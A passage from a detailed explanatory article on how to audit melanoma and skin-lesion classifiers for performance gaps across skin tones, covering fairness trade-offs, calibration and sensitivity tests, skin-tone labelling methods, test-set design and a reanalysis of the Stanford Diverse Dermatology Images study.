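If a and b are the same in both groups, so is the left side. But the right side is the odds of disease, which are 1/9 in one group and 1/99 in the other. All three conditions can therefore hold only if a = 0 and b = 1, meaning every benign lesion scores 0 and every cancer scores 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

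A companion result for yes-or-no flags is that two groups cannot have equal predictive values and also equal false positive and false negative rates when their base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) credits this result to Kleinberg and colleagues and to Alexandra Chouldechova, who worked on it at the same time. For positive predictive value, it follows from the odds formula, because multiplying unequal starting odds by the same sensitivity / (1 − specificity) gives unequal results.

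With base rates of 10% and 1%, the theorem implies that some measure has to differ between lighter and darker skin, so finding one that does is not evidence of a defect. The theorem doesn't excuse any particular gap either. For example, it doesn't explain a drop in ROC-AUC from 0.92 to 0.75. Yang and colleagues' models for spotting X-rays with no disease showed the tension between measures in practice. Models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 across age groups and −0.64 across racial groups.

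Developers could try to remove skin tone information from the model. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that this either has no effect or lowers accuracy when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. Removing skin tone changes the model only if skin tone helped to predict the diagnosis in training, and it preserves test accuracy only if skin tone is uninformative in the test data. Both conditions can hold only if the two datasets differ. The method therefore makes sense for a developer who believes that the low cancer rate on dark skin is an artifact of the training set, but it lowers accuracy if the rate is real.

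### Telling a shifted cut-off from lost skill

An auditor usually has a classifier's scores and no direct view of how it produced them. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Test | Uses skin tone as an accurate clue | Does not use skin tone | Has lost skill on darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC within each group | Equal | Equal | Lower on darker skin |
| Calibration on darker skin | Correct | Predicted risks too high | No fixed pattern |
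| Sensitivity and specificity at one threshold | Sensitivity lower, specificity higher | Equal | Often both lower |
| Darkening the skin around a fixed lesion | Score falls | Score unchanged | No fixed pattern |

The table assumes that the disease looks the same in both groups and that cancer is rarer on darker skin.

ROC-AUC has to be calculated separately for each skin-tone group. If the classifier lowers its risk scores for all darker skin by the same amount, the ranking of lesions within that group doesn't change, so neither does the group's ROC-AUC. Pooling the groups also compares lesions across them, such as a cancer on dark skin with a benign mole on light skin, and the lower scores can change which of the two ranks higher. Skin tone can still affect ROC-AUC within a group, because types IV to VI cover a wide range of tones and a model may lower scores most for the darkest skin.

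To check calibration by group, the auditor sorts each group's lesions into bands of predicted risk and plots the share that are malignant in each band. If the points for darker skin fall below the predictions, the model has probably applied the base rate for lighter skin. Points above the predictions suggest that the model lowers its risk estimates for darker skin more than the test data justify. The test set must keep the clinic's natural base rates, because adding cancers would raise the points regardless of how the model treats skin tone. If the model was trained on artificially balanced data, the auditor must first convert its scores to realistic risks, using the same conversion for both groups.

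Calibration has two weaknesses as a test. First, a useless model can pass it. A model that gave every lesion on darker skin a risk of 1% would be perfectly calibrated there but would identify no cancers. Second, too few lesions have a high predicted risk to check the calibration curve where it matters most. In the worked example, 1,000 lesions on darker skin would include only about 18 with a predicted risk of 10% or more, and about four of those would be malignant.

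Comparing sensitivity and specificity doesn't require the model's predicted probabilities. If sensitivity falls and specificity rises, the cut-off has probably moved. If both fall, the model has probably become worse at telling malignant lesions from benign ones. For mixed cases, which are common, a standard calculation from signal detection theory converts sensitivity and specificity into standard deviations of a normal distribution and adds them. The sum estimates the distance between the malignant and benign means, and moving the cut-off does not change it. In the worked example, it is 1 + 1 = 2 on lighter skin and −0.2 + 2.2 = 2 on darker skin.

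The five networks tested in Bogotá show both patterns. ResNet50 had lower sensitivity and specificity on darker skin, and the distance fell from 1.77 to 1.03, which looks like lost skill. MobileNetV2 had higher sensitivity but lower specificity on darker skin, and the distance barely changed (1.28 to 1.11), so most of that gap comes from a shifted cut-off. However, MobileNetV2 flagged benign lesions more often on darker skin, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it treated dark skin as a sign of low risk. Both interpretations are uncertain because there were so few lesions on darker skin.

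Differences between the patients can also shift the cut-off, as they probably did in Murad and colleagues' data, so a shifted cut-off does not prove that the model uses skin tone. To test whether it does, an auditor needs a way to change the skin tone in an image without changing the lesion.

### Editing the skin around the lesion

If a model has fully learned the worked example's base rates of 10% for light skin and 1% for dark skin, changing the skin in an image from light to dark should cut the predicted odds of cancer by a factor of 11. A lesion scored at 50% should then drop to about 8%.

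Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, ran a test of this kind on a melanoma classifier trained on HAM10000. They cut out 150 lesions and pasted each one onto synthetic skin in six tones, from type I to type VI. The classification flipped in 19.8% of the lesion-and-tone pairs, and a lesion's melanoma probability varied by 0.25 on average between its highest and lowest tone. One benign lesion's probability rose from 0.46 to 0.90 when the background darkened, an increase of about elevenfold in the odds.

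A larger audit found an effect in the same direction. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five dermatology classifiers, including two from consumer phone apps. For each classifier, they trained a generative model to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier would label benign and one it would label malignant. Two dermatologists then listed the differences between the versions without knowing which was which. In ordinary clinical photographs, darker background skin was the second most common difference, and it consistently appeared in the malignant version.

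This is the opposite of a low-prevalence shortcut, in which a model lowers its risk scores for darker skin because cancer was rare there in its training data. The effect was most prominent in a classifier trained only on images of light skin, which couldn't have learned that cancer is rare on dark skin. It may instead have learned that dark pigment is a sign of melanoma and applied that to the whole image. Such a model would raise more false alarms on darker skin and miss fewer cancers. A low-prevalence shortcut is possible in theory, but these audits give no example of one. Finding one would probably require a model trained on many images of dark skin, few of which show cancer.

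Both audits have trouble isolating skin tone. DeGrave and colleagues say their images cannot separate skin tone from lighting or camera settings, and some of the darkening was in shadows or right around the lesion, which made the lesion look bigger. But when they shifted the tint of 20,260 images directly, they confirmed that color alone affects the scores. Pinker images got lower scores from one classifier and higher scores from another.

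Attia and Mukherjee avoided generative models partly because a generator can alter the lesion along with the skin, and it has few real images of lesions on dark skin to learn from. Their cut-and-paste method keeps the lesion's pixels but relies on automatic outlines to find the lesion. These overlapped only moderately with dermatologists' outlines (the shared area averaged 42% of the combined area), so some edits probably repainted part of the lesion or left a ring of the old skin. The classifier may also have been reacting to an unfamiliar background of any kind. Retraining it on lesions pasted onto varied skin tones cut the flips to 5.4%. But in a related test, which measured accuracy after a background swap, training on random backgrounds that did not imitate skin tones worked just as well.

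On 100 real images of darker skin, half of them melanomas, the retraining raised accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.66. The original classifier had scored 0.85 on HAM10000, so its sensitivity to the background seems to explain little of the drop. A lesion cut from light skin and pasted onto dark skin keeps the colors and contrast it had on light skin.

Fully generated images can have a more basic problem, which is that skin tone may not follow the labelled skin type. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) generated 81,600 melanoma images, with equal numbers for each skin type, but the skin did not get steadily darker from type I to type VI. They concluded that synthetic images help in checking fairness, but their results for one classifier, MelaNet, suggest otherwise. Its sensitivity on real melanomas was highest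 for type I (0.69) and lowest for type V (0.35), while on generated ones it was highest for type VI (0.70) and lowest for type IV (0.57). An auditor who relied on the generated images would have found a gap less than half as large and identified the wrong skin type as having the lowest sensitivity.

Controls can catch some of these faults. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, built a generator with a separate setting for each of seven lesion features. Raising the pigmentation setting also increased the blue-white haze that dermatologists associate with melanoma, and by their measure the haze changed more than the pigmentation did. Before they corrected the generator, about 80% of its test images had colors outside the normal range for real photographs. They also ran the audit on 18 classifiers trained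 on shuffled diagnoses, which removed any real link between image and diagnosis, and some of these still gave statistically significant responses. The real melanoma classifiers responded to pigmentation about four times as strongly as those trained on shuffled diagnoses.

The same check would work for skin tone. An auditor could run the skin-tone edits on a classifier trained on shuffled labels, and repaint each lesion's background in its original tone to see how much the editing alone moves the score. A change in score would suggest that the model uses skin tone only if it were much larger than the change in either control. Its direction would show whether the model treats darker skin as safer or more suspicious.

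## Building a test set that can answer the question

To find out whether a classifier really does worse on darker skin, an auditor needs photographs with reliable labels for skin tone and diagnosis, and enough cancers in each skin-tone group. Published test sets often lack at least one of these, which can create a false performance gap between groups or hide a real one.

### Measuring skin tone

The Fitzpatrick type, the usual label, records how skin reacts to sun, so it can be a poor guide to how skin looks in a photo. DermaSensor, for example, is a handheld device that shines light on a lesion and classifies the light scattered back. In its main trial, 276 of the 1,005 participants had types IV to VI, but only 29 participants were not white, and seven were Black, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*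 (2024). At least 247 of the 276 were therefore white, and most of them presumably had light skin that tans easily.

The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed, has ten shades that a rater compares with the skin. A colorimeter is an instrument that measures color on the skin itself, so the patient has to be present. For archives that contain only photographs, researchers often compute the individual typology angle (ITA) from pixels of healthy skin around the lesion:

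ITA = arctan[(L − 50) / b] × 180/π

L is lightness, from 0 to 100, and b is yellowness, which is negative for bluish colors. Higher angles mean lighter skin. With L = 70 and b = 15, the angle is 53°, which Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues classify as light in *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (2019). If dim lighting lowers L to 55 without changing b, the angle falls to 18° and the same skin counts as tanned.

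The angle also depends on which pixels are used to compute it. Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*, compared several published ways of computing it on the ISIC 2018 challenge images, the same 10,015 images as HAM10000. One method uses a neural network to find healthy skin and takes median values. Another samples eight small patches near the edge of the image and keeps the lightest. Most images that the patch method put in the darkest of six categories fell into the second lightest under the network method.

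Part of the disagreement came from the code's use of the ordinary arctangent. Lighting or camera settings can give pale skin a slight blue tint, which makes b negative, and the function then returns a very low angle. With L = 70 and b = −2, it returns −84°, in the darkest category, when the correct angle is 96°, in the lightest. Switching to a version of the function that handles negative values moved about 22% of the images into the lightest category.

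Kalb and colleagues then calculated balanced accuracy by skin tone from one classifier's predictions, changing only the tone labels. With the network method, accuracy fell from the lightest category to the fourth. With the original patch method, it was lowest at both extremes. With the corrected patch method, it was lowest on the lightest skin and tended to rise as skin got darker. An auditor could have used the same predictions to report bias against dark skin or against light skin, depending on the labeling method.

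Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, tested the methods on 64 patients at a New York cancer center, with roughly equal numbers of each Fitzpatrick type. The table shows the agreement they found, where 1 is perfect, though the statistics used for raters and for instruments differ slightly.

| Method | Basis | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Monk scale, in person | Ten shades | 0.75 between two raters |
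| Pantone SkinTone Guide, in person | 138 swatches | 0.37 (undertone) and 0.45 (pigment) between two raters |
| Colorimeter | Instrument on the skin | 0.98 between three readings |
| Monk scale, from body photographs | Ten shades | 0.61 to 0.66 with the same rater in person |
| ITA from close-up dermoscopic images | Pixels | 0.00 to 0.19 with the colorimeter |

The last row shows that the computed angles were almost unrelated to the skin color that the instrument measured on the same patients. This is a problem for anyone who wants to label an old archive from its pixels.

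Colorimeter readings clustered more tightly within Monk shades than within Fitzpatrick types, although no scale separated skin colors cleanly. The comparison slightly disadvantages the Fitzpatrick scale, because each patient had one type for the whole body while raters chose a Monk shade for each site. When Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma classifier on 587 lesions presumed benign, score distributions differed more between distant Monk shades than between distant Fitzpatrick types, and average scores were higher at Monk shades 8 and 9. Only 38 lesions had those shades, and because the set contained no cancers, the result applies only to false alarms.

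For a new test set, it is best to measure skin tone when the photograph is taken, with a colorimeter if possible and otherwise with two raters using the Monk scale. Labelling errors distort the results more than their rate suggests because cancer is rarer on dark skin. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 lesions labelled as dark skin are actually on light skin, and that 10% of lesions on light skin and 1% on dark skin are cancers. The 100 mislabelled lesions include ten cancers and the 900 correctly labelled ones include nine, so more than half of the cancers in the "dark" group are on light skin. If the classifier's sensitivity is 80% on light skin and 60% on dark, the auditor will measure about 71% in the "dark" group, and the gap will appear to be about 10 points instead of 20.

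### Archives with almost no dark skin

Kinyanjui and colleagues were among the first to check how skin-disease classifiers perform across skin tones. They trained one model on the ISIC 2018 images and another on 4,467 clinical photographs covering 136 skin diseases, then plotted accuracy against ITA. On the ISIC images, the slope was zero to three decimal places, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.001 per degree. On the clinical photographs, it was −0.002, with an interval from −0.003 to −0.001. They reported no clear trend in either dataset, but the interval for the clinical photographs excludes zero, and the negative slope means accuracy was higher on darker skin, by about two percentage points for every ten degrees.

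We can learn little about dark skin from either slope, because the archives contained so few images of it. Most of the images had angles between 34.5° and 48°, which correspond to light or intermediate skin. When Kalb and colleagues reanalyzed the ISIC images, the network method and the corrected patch method both classified only eight of the 10,015 as type IV or darker. A dermatologist judged that the skin in those eight was probably type III or lighter, so the methods had probably mistaken dark photographs for dark skin. A flat line across lighter skin can't rule out a steep drop on darker skin, and Kinyanjui and colleagues acknowledged that they needed more comprehensive data.

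They also dropped some disease classes photographed on palms and soles, where skin tone is hard to judge. The DermaSensor trial left out palms, soles and nails as well. Both decisions are reasonable, but they exclude acral melanomas, which are among the cancers that matter most to the comparison.

A Duke University study included non-white patients, but very few. In *Use of convolutional neural networks in skin lesion analysis*, Wong, Ratliff and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier on 488 smartphone images of biopsied lesions. Its ROC-AUC was 0.78 for the 460 lesions from white patients and 0.90 for the 28 from non-white patients. They called the two results comparable but warned that only four of the 28 lesions were malignant.

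Four malignant and 24 benign lesions make 96 malignant-benign pairs, and the classifier ranked 86 of them correctly. Each cancer is in a quarter of the pairs, so one unusual photograph of a cancer could move the ROC-AUC by as much as 0.25. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 1, so the classifier could be much better on non-white patients than on white ones, or clearly worse.

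When Wong and colleagues grouped the same images by skin tone, the order reversed, with 0.80 on light skin and 0.76 on medium and dark skin combined. At least 101 of the 129 lesions in that second group must have come from white patients, since only 28 lesions in the whole test set came from anyone else. The result is also weak evidence about the darkest skin, because only 1.4% of lesions in the larger Duke collection were on skin that the raters considered dark (types V and VI).

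### Biopsy labels and unbiopsied lesions

A biopsy gives the most reliable diagnosis, but pathologists do not always agree. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* (2019) cites two US studies of melanoma diagnosis that found discordant results in 14% and 19% of cases. Test sets therefore need a rule for borderline lesions. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis* (2023) reports the PROVE-AI study, in which two dermatologists reviewed each borderline pathology report without seeing the classifier's score and a third settled disagreements. An auditor can also report the results twice, once counting borderline lesions as malignant and once as benign.

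Doctors can't biopsy every harmless mole, so most collections use weaker labels for many benign lesions. *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina* (2023) reports that biopsy confirmed the diagnosis for 53% of images in HAM10000 and 58% in PAD-UFES-20, both public collections. In *The SLICE-3D dataset* (2024), a set of 400,000 lesion images, pathology confirmed every malignant label, but most of the other lesions never had a biopsy and were assumed to be benign. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, accept mixed labels where biopsying every lesion would be unethical or impractical, provided researchers report them openly.

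The classifier and the doctor may miss the same cancers. Suppose that ten of 1,000 lesions on dark skin are malignant, and doctors biopsy seven of the ten but label the other three benign by eye. If the classifier flags six of the seven and none of the three, its measured sensitivity is 6 in 7, or 86%, but its true sensitivity is 6 in 10, or 60%. The three missed cancers are also counted as correctly cleared. If doctors overlook more cancers on dark skin than on light skin, the test set will hide the failure that the auditor is looking for.

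Using only biopsied lesions avoids guessing at labels but changes which lesions are in the test set. Doctors biopsy what looks suspicious, so the set excludes obviously benign moles and any cancers that looked harmless. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, found that nine of 11 prospective studies had restricted entry to pigmented, melanocytic or suspicious lesions. They expect this to make sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. DermaSensor's developers saw this effect on specificity while tuning their device. Specificity was 20.6% on benign lesions that doctors had biopsied and 33.0% on those they had not.

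Testing on biopsied lesions can distort the comparison if doctors choose which lesions to biopsy differently by skin tone. Lower specificity in both groups would matter much less. Suppose a classifier correctly labels as benign 95% of ordinary benign lesions and 50% of suspicious-looking ones, whatever the skin tone. On light skin, doctors biopsy only the suspicious-looking ones. On dark skin, they are less sure of what they see, and half of the benign lesions they biopsy are ordinary. Specificity among biopsied lesions will be 50% on light skin and 72.5% on dark skin, entirely because of the doctors' choices.

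In the Duke collection, 59% of the biopsied lesions on light skin were malignant, against 15% on dark skin. Doctors may have had a lower threshold for biopsy on dark skin, or cancer may be so rare there that even suspicious lesions are mostly benign. We can't tell which from these percentages. A better test set would include unbiopsied lesions from both groups, followed for long enough to catch cancers that the first examination missed.

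### How many cancers the comparison needs

Suppose that sensitivity is 0.80 on lighter skin, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a fall to 0.70 on darker skin. The usual formula for the number of malignant lesions in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sensitivities. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that a real fall of this size would give a significant result four times in five. Filling in the numbers:

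n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Only malignant lesions count toward the 290. If the auditor collects lesions as they arrive at a clinic and 1% are malignant, the auditor needs about 29,000 lesions on darker skin to find 290 cancers.

| Sensitivity falls from 0.80 to | Malignant lesions per group | Lesions at a 10% base rate | Lesions at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1,090 | 10,900 | 109,000 |
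| 0.70 | 290 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 0.60 | 78 | 780 | 7,800 |
| 0.50 | 36 | 360 | 3,600 |

Extra cancers on light skin reduce the number needed on dark skin, but however many the auditor adds, detecting a fall in sensitivity to 0.70 still takes about 165 on dark skin. Specificity is far easier to test. The same formula gives 290 benign lesions, and the first 300 or so patients will usually provide that many.

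Few clinics could collect 29,000 lesions on dark skin. In a British teledermatology study, *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2024), 25 of 622 patients (4%) had skin types IV to VI. At that share and a 1% base rate, a clinic would need to photograph about 725,000 lesions to get 29,000 on dark skin. Another British trial, *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (2023), found no cancers in patients with types V and VI, so it could not measure sensitivity for them. Its discussion suggests that reliable results for darker skin may have to come from monitoring after a product is in use. That is probably realistic, but patients with darker skin will then be using the product before anyone knows how many of their cancers it misses.

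Melanoma is rare on dark skin, which gives people an excuse for a classifier's poor results there and also makes those results hard to demonstrate. With the 79 and 19 malignant lesions in the Bogotá test set, an auditor would have only about a 14% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70. We would therefore expect a set that size to show no significant difference whether or not the classifier was worse.

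Regulators face the same problem. The DermaSensor trial included 12 melanomas or severely atypical moles in patients with skin types IV to VI. The device flagged ten and primary care doctors flagged eight, which the FDA said in its summary suggested a margin of safety. But the difference is two lesions, and the 95% confidence interval for the device's sensitivity runs from about 52% to 98%. The FDA acknowledged the small numbers and advised doctors to rely mainly on their own concern when referring these patients with suspicious pigmented lesions.

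### Consecutive and enriched samples

A consecutive sample takes every eligible lesion that reaches a clinic over some period. It keeps the clinic's base rate and mix of lesions, so it can support every measure, including predictive values and calibration. But it contains few cancers, and it stops being consecutive if many lesions drop out. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) reported on a classifier at two British hospitals that saw 14,500 cases, but their accuracy figures rest on 8,571 lesions that the classifier had assessed and that had confirmed outcomes. An audit of such a service should count the missing lesions by skin tone, in case the software rejects more photographs of dark skin or patients with dark skin are harder to follow up.

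To build an enriched sample, the auditor selects lesions by diagnosis, searching the pathology records of several hospitals for cancers on dark skin and adding a random sample of benign lesions. With 290 of each, 580 lesions per group can estimate sensitivity as precisely as 29,000 would without enrichment. Finding 290 melanomas on dark skin is still hard. The registry study of almost half a million melanoma patients included only about five times that many Black patients. Including other skin cancers would make the target easier to reach, but the test would no longer measure sensitivity for melanoma alone.

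Enriching the test set with cancers doesn't change sensitivity, specificity or ROC-AUC if the cancers and benign lesions are each typical of those in that group. Before calculating predictive values or calibration, the auditor has to restore the real base rate. If half the set is malignant and the real base rate is 1%, giving each benign lesion a weight of 99 produces one cancer per 99 benign lesions.

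The base rate has to come from a consecutive sample, but that sample can be much smaller than 29,000. About 4,200 lesions are enough to estimate a base rate of 1% to within 0.3 percentage points.

| Measure | Consecutive sample | Enriched sample | Biopsied lesions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Yes | No | Only among biopsied lesions |
| Sensitivity | Yes, but imprecise when cancer is rare | Yes, if the cancers are typical | Probably too high |
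| Specificity | Yes | Yes, if the benign lesions are a random sample | Probably too low |
| ROC-AUC | Yes, but imprecise when cancer is rare | Yes, if both classes are typical | Only among suspicious lesions |
| Accuracy, predictive values and F1 | Yes | After reweighting | Only among biopsied lesions |
| Calibration | Yes, but imprecise at high risks | After reweighting | Only among biopsied lesions |

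The table assumes reliable labels. In an enriched sample, it is harder to ensure that the cases are typical. For example, specialist cancer centers may see more advanced tumors. If most of the dark-skin cancers come from one hospital and most of the light-skin cancers from another, an effect of different cameras can look like an effect of skin tone. The auditor should therefore take both groups from the same hospitals and years, using the same inclusion rules.

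A good design combines the two kinds of sample. It can use a few thousand consecutive lesions on darker skin to estimate the base rate and specificity, and cancers from the same hospitals' pathology records to estimate sensitivity.

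## Comparing skin tones at equal prevalence and diagnosis

Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photographs from Stanford University's clinics, is the closest thing to a direct test of the two explanations. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled it for *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022) so that cancers would make up the same share of the lesions on light and dark skin. If a classifier does worse on the dark skin in this set, a difference in cancer prevalence among the test images can't be the reason.

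### How the Stanford researchers matched the lesions

The researchers started with patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino and had a biopsy between 2010 and 2020. The clinics photograph every biopsied lesion from about six inches away, usually with a smartphone. Two dermatologists confirmed each patient's Fitzpatrick type using notes from an in-person visit and the available photographs.

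For each lesion on type V or VI skin, the researchers looked for one with the same pathological diagnosis on type I or II skin. The two patients had to be of the same sex, within ten years of each other in age, and diagnosed within the same three-year period, because phone cameras improved over the decade. When the researchers found no such match, they accepted a patient with a similar diagnosis, such as a different non-melanoma skin cancer, who met most of the other criteria. The lesions on type III and IV skin were an unmatched convenience sample.

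| Skin type | Benign | Malignant | Malignant share | Common cancers among the malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 159 | 49 | 23.6% | 42 |
| III–IV | 167 | 74 | 30.7% | 65 |
| V–VI | 159 | 48 | 23.2% | 16 |

The base rates for light and dark skin differ by 0.4 percentage points, so prevalence could move accuracy by 0.4 points at most. The difference in the kinds of cancer, which the matching did not equalize, is more troubling. As the last column shows, six in seven of the cancers on light skin were common ones (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma), but only one in three on dark skin. The rest included mycosis fungoides (a lymphoma of the skin), Kaposi sarcoma, and cancers that had spread to the skin from elsewhere.

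### Three classifiers and three dermatologists

Daneshjou and colleagues tested three classifiers. ModelDerm is an online tool trained on photographs of white and Asian patients. DeepDerm follows the design of a well-known 2017 classifier and was trained on a mixture of clinical and dermoscopic images, mostly of white patients. The researchers trained the third model the same way as DeepDerm, but only on HAM10000. Three dermatologists also judged each photograph as benign or malignant, and their majority vote counted as their answer.

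| | ROC-AUC, types I–II | ROC-AUC, types V–VI | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 (0.55–0.73) | 0.55 (0.46–0.64) | 0.41, 0.12 | 0.75, 0.89 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 (0.50–0.71) | 0.50 (0.41–0.58) | 0.69, 0.23 | 0.38, 0.68 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 (0.63–0.79) | 0.57 (0.48–0.67) | 0.02, 0.06 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| Dermatologists | 0.75 (0.68–0.81) | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) | 0.84, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.79 |

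(Brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. In the last two columns, the value for types I–II comes first.)

All three classifiers ranked lesions less well on dark skin, but the intervals for light and dark skin overlap. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, so an interval for the gap itself is more informative. Estimated from the published intervals, it is roughly −0.04 to 0.22 for ModelDerm, −0.03 to 0.25 for DeepDerm and 0.03 to 0.27 for the HAM10000 model, and only the last excludes zero. The agreement among the three classifiers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three were tested on the same 48 cancers on dark skin.

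The gaps in sensitivity are much clearer. ModelDerm caught 20 of 49 cancers on light skin and 6 of 48 on dark skin (p = 0.0025). DeepDerm caught 34 and 11 (p = 0.000006). The HAM10000 model flagged almost nothing in either group, so we can't use its sensitivity to compare skin tones. Daneshjou and colleagues had set each model's threshold on its original data, as a company would before selling a product, and the HAM10000 threshold transferred badly.

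The paper's text gives the dermatologists' sensitivity as 0.72 on light skin and 0.59 on dark skin, with a p-value of 0.0000088. With 49 and 48 cancers, those rates would give a p-value of about 0.2. The correct figures are almost certainly 0.84 on light skin and 0.40 on dark skin, which appear in the paper's detailed results and fit the published p-value.

None of the classifiers performed well, even on light skin. Their developers had reported ROC-AUCs between 0.88 and 0.94 on the original test data, but the classifiers scored between 0.56 and 0.67 on the full Stanford set. Part of the drop is probably due to image type, since the HAM10000 model was trained only on dermoscopic images and the Stanford images are ordinary photographs. Every lesion in the set had also looked suspicious enough for a doctor to biopsy.

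### Fewer flags on dark skin

ModelDerm and DeepDerm had lower sensitivity but higher specificity on dark skin than on light skin, the pattern a shifted cut-off would produce. Cancer was equally common in the two groups, but ModelDerm flagged about 29% of lesions as malignant on light skin and 11% on dark skin, and DeepDerm flagged about 64% and 30%.

DeepDerm's results show why an auditor needs both kinds of measure. Its ROC-AUC on dark skin was 0.50, which means it flagged lesions there roughly at random. Lowering its threshold for dark skin until it flagged 64% of lesions there too would catch about 64% of the cancers and close most of the gap in sensitivity. But patients would have more biopsies, and the classifier would be no better at distinguishing cancers from benign lesions.

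The Stanford comparison can't show whether the two classifiers had learned to treat dark skin as a sign of low risk, because it compares different lesions on different patients. Skin-editing audits found the opposite effect in other models. The dermatologists also flagged fewer lesions on dark skin. They know that skin cancer is rarer in people with dark skin and may have required stronger evidence before flagging a lesion, or they may have found the warning signs harder to see in a photograph.

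### The uncommon cancers

Daneshjou and colleagues repeated the analysis without uncommon diseases, which they defined mainly as those with an incidence below 1 in 10,000. ModelDerm then no longer did worse on dark skin (its ROC-AUC was 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark skin), and neither did the dermatologists (0.80 and 0.81). DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and the HAM10000 model (0.75 and 0.62) still did worse on dark skin, but only 16 cancers were left in that group, so either gap could be due to chance.

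Subtracting the common cancers from the totals shows how each reader did on both kinds. The published rates imply these counts:

| Cancers caught | Common, light skin | Common, dark skin | Uncommon, light skin | Uncommon, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 19 of 42 | 4 of 16 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 32 |
| DeepDerm | 30 of 42 | 5 of 16 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 32 |
| Dermatologists | 39 of 42 | 10 of 16 | 2 of 7 | 9 of 32 |

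The dermatologists caught about the same share of uncommon cancers on light skin (29%) as on dark skin (28%). They did much worse on uncommon cancers than on common ones, and two-thirds of the cancers on dark skin were uncommon. Some of their apparent difficulty with dark skin therefore came from the higher share of uncommon cancers.

That doesn't fully explain the gap, because sensitivity was lower on dark skin for common cancers as well. DeepDerm caught 71% of them on light skin and 31% on dark skin, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). For ModelDerm, the rates were 45% and 25% (p ≈ 0.23 by the same test), so the evidence that it is less sensitive on dark skin is weak once rare cancers are excluded.

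Comparing only common diseases still leaves a lot uncontrolled. The researchers didn't match lesions on body site or stage, and they classed diseases as common or uncommon without regard to subtype, so an acral melanoma on the sole counts as an ordinary melanoma. Two basal cell carcinomas can also differ greatly in how easy they are to recognize. If doctors biopsied lesions on dark skin for different reasons, the benign lesions may differ in difficulty too. The paper does rule out some simpler explanations. Photo quality didn't differ significantly between the groups. Rulers and pen marks, which were associated with worse results for DeepDerm, appeared less often in the images of dark skin, which should have helped its performance on them.

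### Retraining on the Stanford images

To test whether a better-trained classifier could do well on the same photographs, Daneshjou and colleagues first retrained DeepDerm with three methods designed to even out performance across groups. GroupDRO concentrates training on whichever group has the highest error, while CORAL and CDANN train the model to represent images from different groups in similar ways. ROC-AUC stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on light skin and between 0.45 and 0.50 on dark skin.

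The researchers took this as a sign that the training data lacked diversity, which is plausible, but the methods had little chance of working. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, explains that the training images had no skin-type labels. The researchers therefore had to use the images' five sources as a stand-in for skin tone. Those sources contained mostly white patients, so evening out performance across them was unlikely to make a model better on dark skin.

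Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new images, worked much better. The researchers split the Stanford set randomly 20 times, each time using 60% for training, 20% for choosing the best version and 20% for testing. They couldn't fine-tune ModelDerm because they had access only to its output.

| ROC-AUC | Types I–II, before | Types V–VI, before | Types I–II, after | Types V–VI, after |
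|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 model | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Further training raised DeepDerm's performance on dark skin from chance to 0.74, so the photographs contained information that the original models had not used. This is the study's best evidence against the explanation that photographs of cancer on dark skin simply hold less information.

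The result doesn't show which change in the training data mattered, because the new images added dark skin, uncommon cancers, smartphone photographs and Stanford's biopsy practices all at once. Each test split had only about ten cancers on dark skin, and the published intervals describe variation between different splits of the same images, so they understate the uncertainty about new patients. The researchers describe splitting the set by skin tone and diagnosis but not by patient. In the 2021 version, 440 images came from 390 patients, so a few patients may have been in both the training and the test images.

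### Newer models on the same images

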